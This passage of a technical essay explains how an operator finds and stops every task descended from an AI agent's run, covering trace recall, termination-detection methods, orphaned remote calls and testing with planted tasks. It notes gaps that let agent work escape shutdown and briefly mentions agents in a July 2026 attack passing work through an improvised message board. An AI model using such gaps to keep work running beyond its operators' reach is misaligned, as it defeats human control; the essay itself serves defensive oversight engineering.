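The search should also check the order of events, following an edge out of a task only if the edge's event happened after the event that led the search there. Wong and Chen point out that a path in their graph doesn't by itself show that information flowed along it. Suppose R sent an instruction on Tuesday to an agent that had started a job on Monday. The graph has an edge from R to the agent and another from the agent to the job, but R can't have caused the job.

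### The completed list

With every span in one store, parent fields alone would lead to six of the eight descendants. Here they lead to only three. The outside company keeps E's spans, G has no instrumentation, and H's spans haven't arrived because H is still running. The other records fill the gaps:

| Records added | New tasks | Recall so far | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| parent fields | A, B, F | 3/8 (37.5%) | the tracing system kept R's trace, and the spans arrived |
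| span links and saved trace context | C, D | 5/8 (62.5%) | A's messages and D's row carried context, and C's span is still in the store |
| workflow histories | H | 6/8 (75%) | A started H as a child workflow, and the engine still has H's history |
| process records | G | 7/8 (87.5%) | a collector on B's machine recorded F starting G |
| provider job identifiers | E | 8/8 (100%) | the provider's reply reached B, and B's program saved the job ID |

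D has no span yet, so the search finds it through the trace context in its row, which works like a link back to C. If each of the five assumptions independently held 90 percent of the time, the list would be complete only 59 percent of the time.

The operator then checks the state of each task:

| Task | Weakest evidence on its best path | State | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | reported | ended | nothing |
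| B | reported | ended | nothing |
| C | reported | finished, shared with another agent | don't undo its work without asking the other agent's owner |
| D | reported | due in 42 days, also shared | ask the same owner, then delete the row |
| E | reported | running at the outside company | ask the company to cancel the job |
| F | reported | finished | nothing |
| G | reported | running | kill its control group |
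| H | reported | running | terminate it by its workflow ID |

Every path begins with a span that an agent's own program reported, so no path can have a stronger label than "reported". The last step to G is observed and the last step to H is required, but the path to G also depends on the report that R started B, and the path to H depends on the report that R started A. If R had also run as a workflow and had started A as a child workflow, the whole path to H would be "required".

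A span can't show that a task is running now, so the operator has to query the workflow engine, the machine, the job table and the provider to fill in the state column. If one of them doesn't respond, the state is "unknown", which the operator shouldn't read as "finished". Wong and Chen's tool, ExecWeave, similarly doesn't invent an exit event to complete the graph when a process outlives the command that started it.

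Completing the list doesn't repair the running tasks either. *Backstitch* notes that software can restore a missing connection in the record afterwards, but the request's deadline and identity have to reach the work while it runs. If a cancellation signal never reached G, adding the missing edge to the graph won't deliver it, so the operator has to stop each task separately.

### New tasks during the search

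The list can be out of date before the operator finishes reading it. Suppose the search looks up H's children at 12:00:00, H starts another workflow a second later, and the operator terminates H at 12:00:05. If the new workflow also has the "abandon" policy, it keeps running and isn't on the list.

Repeating the search helps only if the operator stops tasks faster than they multiply. Suppose a pass stops every task that was running when the pass began, but each of those tasks leaves an average of *m* new ones running. Starting from 100 tasks:

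| | After 1 pass | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 0.8 |
| *m* = 1.5 | 150 | 225 | 338 |

Blocking new tasks first is therefore better. A company could keep a list of stopped root identifiers and have every tool, queue worker and scheduler check it before starting anything. C's worker could then skip A's messages and still process the other agent's. For work that doesn't carry the identifier, the operator can freeze control groups and revoke any API key issued only for R's run.

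A start that passed the check just before the block may still be in progress, so the operator has to search again afterwards. Even when a search finds nothing new, the operator has to check the job table and the dead-letter queue for work that hasn't started.

A single check can also give the wrong answer because it can't look everywhere at once. Suppose a program visits three machines and asks each one whether it is idle and how many tasks it has sent and received:

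1. The program visits machine 2, which is idle and has sent and received nothing.
2. Machine 1 sends a task to machine 2 and becomes idle. The program visits machine 1 and counts one task sent.
3. Machine 2 receives the task and sends another to machine 3, which finishes it. The program visits machine 3 and counts one task received.

Every machine was idle when the program visited, and the totals match at one sent and one received. But machine 2 is still working.

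*Revisiting Credit Distribution Algorithms for Distributed Termination Detection* (Bosilca, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called Four Counters that avoids this mistake. It waits for each machine to become idle, adds up the two totals, and repeats the pass until the totals match each other and those of the previous pass. In this example, the second pass counts two sent and two received, which differs from the first. If nothing else happens, the third pass gives the same totals, and the method reports that the work has finished.

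### Counting until everything has finished

Four Counters belongs to *termination detection*, the study of how to tell when work spread across many machines has ended. Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) considered a case very close to R's, in which one machine starts a computation and other machines may repeatedly delegate parts of it. They called this a *diffusing computation*, and their method requires one signal back for every message that hands out work.

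Each task counts the messages it has sent that haven't yet been answered with a signal. It also records which senders it still has to answer. It can answer most messages at any time, but it must hold back the signal to the sender that first gave it work until it has finished and its own count is zero.

In R's tree, F can't signal B until G has signalled F, and B can't signal R until both E and F have signalled B. Dijkstra and Scholten proved that when R's count reaches zero, everything below R has finished, and that the count will reach zero within a limited number of steps after the work ends. The proofs still hold when a task receives work from several others and when it becomes active again after finishing.

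The count shows whether anything is left but doesn't identify it. The method doesn't require a task to record which tasks it gave work to, so an operator can't use it to find G. The operator can use the count to check whether the merged list might be missing something.

### Credit that has to add up

Huang and Mattern independently proposed another method, which Bosilca and colleagues call credit distribution and others call weight-throwing. A controlling program gives the first task a credit of 1. Whenever a task starts another, it gives the new task part of its credit. When a task ends, it returns its remaining credit to the controlling program. Once the returned credit adds up to 1, every task has finished.

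With four tasks from the example, each passing on half of its credit, the method works like this:

| Event | R | B | F | G | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R begins | 1 | – | – | – | 0 |
| R starts B | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – | 0 |
| B starts F | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | – | 0 |
| F starts G | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| F ends | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| B ends | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| R ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 7/8 |

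The total is an eighth short, so the operator knows some work remains even if no other record of G exists. A trace can't show this, because if G's span is missing, the trace looks the same as if F had started nothing. The shortfall doesn't show how many tasks are missing, though, because G could have divided its eighth among several others.

The method also accounts for waiting work. If D's row stores D's share of the credit, the total stays short until D has run or someone has deleted the row and returned its credit. A message in a dead-letter queue also keeps the total short. C would need a separate credit for each of its two agents.

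The main obstacle to using this method with agents is that every task has to take part. If F starts G without giving it any credit, F later returns its full quarter, and the total reaches 1 while G is still running. Dijkstra and Scholten's method has the same weakness. If a task receives credit and then crashes, its credit never comes back and the total never reaches 1, which is a safer error for a shutdown than missing a task that is still running.

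If a task can't take part, another program can hold its credit. The wrapper that puts F in its own control group could keep F's credit until the group is empty, which would also cover G. B's program could hold E's credit until the outside company reports that the job has finished, but this wouldn't cover anything E started and left running.

Bosilca and colleagues assume a reliable network, but a broker may deliver the same message to two workers. If both return the message's credit, the surplus can make the total wrong and hide a missing task. The controlling program therefore has to recognise duplicates.

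The other problem is rounding. Computers usually store fractions as double-precision numbers, which keep only 53 binary digits. After 54 halvings, the missing credit can be so small that the computer rounds the total up to 1. An agent that starts 54 tasks one after another would reach that point. Mattern solved this by storing only the number of halvings, and exact fractions would also work.

### Machines that come back

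Restarts are a problem for any of these methods. *On Detecting Termination in the Crash-Recovery Model* (Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal, 2007) proves that if crashed machines may recover, no method can reliably detect that a computation has ended unless it can tell a temporary crash from a permanent one.

The proof compares two cases in which only one task is running when its machine crashes. In the first, the machine never restarts, so the work has ended and a correct method must eventually announce this. In the second, the machine restarts after the announcement and resumes the task. The two cases look identical from outside until the restart, so the method also announces in the second case that the work has ended, which is false.

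An operator can avoid the problem by making the crash permanent. If B's machine is off, the operator can delete its disk or remove G from the programs it starts automatically, and can cancel the credentials G would use.

Freiling and colleagues also considered an easier goal, which allows a method to make a limited number of false announcements and withdraw them later. This is possible if no machine keeps crashing and recovering forever and the method eventually learns which machines are up. A company could likewise mark "R has stopped" as provisional until every machine that ran part of R's work has either come back and been checked or is permanently gone.

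### Orphaned remote calls

In *Remote Procedure Call*, Nelson (1981) studied how to stop work whose originator has gone, which is closer to the operator's problem. A program on one computer calls a procedure on another, which may call one on a third. If the first computer crashes, the others continue with work that nobody is waiting for. Nelson defined an *orphan* as a remote call with at least one ancestor on a crashed machine.

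His first method, *extermination*, finds and kills the orphans. Each machine keeps a list of the machines it has called, in storage that survives a crash, and adds each new machine to the list before calling it for the first time. After a crash, it sends every machine on the list an order to kill the calls. Those machines pass the order on to any machines they called for that work.

Nelson considered logging every call, which would have located each orphan exactly, but thought this would probably take too long. On the fastest computers he tested, a simple remote call took 149 microseconds, so even a quick write to storage would have slowed it considerably. An agent's model calls usually take seconds, so a company can write a "started by" record before every task with little added delay.

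Extermination can go on forever if a machine with orphans is itself down or cut off from the network. Nelson's second method, *expiration*, doesn't have this problem. Every remote call carries an expiry time, which all the work below it inherits, and each machine regularly kills whatever has expired. Nobody needs a list, and machines that have lost contact with each other still do their part. After a failure, the longest wait is

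2 × expiry interval + largest difference between clocks

The wait includes one interval for the calls to expire and another because each machine checks only once per interval. With a ten-minute interval and clocks within a second of each other, the wait is 20 minutes and one second.

A short interval would also kill legitimate work, which matters for agents that run for days. Nelson describes an improvement by Lampson in which a machine lets a task whose deadline has passed request more time from its parent before killing it. The parent then sends a request to its own parent, and so on up to the root. The task gets an extension only if all its ancestors are still there.

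A company could use the same idea to control agents. Each task would have to renew its permission every ten minutes, and the operator could stop R's tree by refusing renewals. If ancestors may finish before their descendants, as A did, tasks should ask a central service instead of an ancestor and give it R's root identifier. D would ask for permission when it starts on day 45, so it wouldn't need to carry a deadline while it waits. The limits are the same as for credit, since E's machines would have to enforce a customer's expiry times.

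Nelson also describes a scheme that resembles the root identifier. Everything below a root call inherits a unique ID. To stop the work, a machine broadcasts that ID to all the others, and machines that are down get the message when they recover. It is hard to guarantee that every machine eventually receives the message, especially when part of the network is cut off.

Nelson hadn't implemented his extermination and expiration algorithms when he published them, so the dissertation offers designs and arguments for them, not test results.

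### Measuring recall with planted tasks

The completed list for R has 100 percent recall, but only because the example states in advance what R started. A company can create the same situation on purpose by planting harmless tasks and checking how many a search finds:

1. A test agent starts tasks through every mechanism that real agents use, such as queues, timers, retries, scripts and outside services.
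2. Each planted task reports its existence and its identifiers to a separate log, which the search can't read.
3. Someone who doesn't know what was planted searches for the test agent's descendants.
4. The company compares the result with the separate log.

Wong and Chen tested their process collector in a similar way. Their test program kept its own record of each child process it started, including the process ID, and varied the timing so that the children didn't always start at the same point in the collector's cycle. A child counted as found only if the collector's periodic checks had recorded it.

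The uncertainty depends on how many tasks the company plants. These are 95 percent intervals, calculated with the Wilson method that Wong and Chen used:

| Planted | Found | Likely range of the true recall |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 89–100% |
| 100 | 95 | 89–98% |
| 300 | 285 | 92–97% |
| 300 | 300 | 99–100% |

So even a perfect result with 30 tasks is compatible with missing one descendant in ten.

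The ranges also assume that each planted task is an independent test, but 100 tasks sent through one queue reveal little more than a few would. It is better to spread them over many queues, machines and programming languages. Some should also be far from the root, because 91 percent of the 123 sampled broken calls in *Backstitch* were at least five levels deep in the network of services.

Results for each mechanism are more useful than one overall figure. Suppose a company plants 20 tasks through each of five mechanisms and finds 95 of the 100, but all five missed tasks were started by timers. Recall for timers is 75 percent, with a likely range of 53 to 89 percent. If real agents start 40 percent of their tasks with timers, and the search finds all the others, overall recall for those tasks is 90 percent instead of 95.

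The company should also plant decoys, such as an unrelated agent that runs a script with the same name at the same time. Any decoy that ends up on the list lowers the search's precision. After the search, the operator can practise stopping the planted tasks and use the separate log to check that they no longer send reports.

Breaks that the tests reveal take time to fix. *Backstitch* describes 20 cases in which engineers needed a median of 90 minutes to diagnose and repair a break by hand, before review and release.

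Planted tasks can test only the mechanisms that someone thought to include. The agents in the July 2026 attack passed work to one another through a message board they had improvised, and a test designed beforehand would probably not have included one. Recall on planted tasks is therefore likely to be higher than recall for an agent that looks for new ways to start work.
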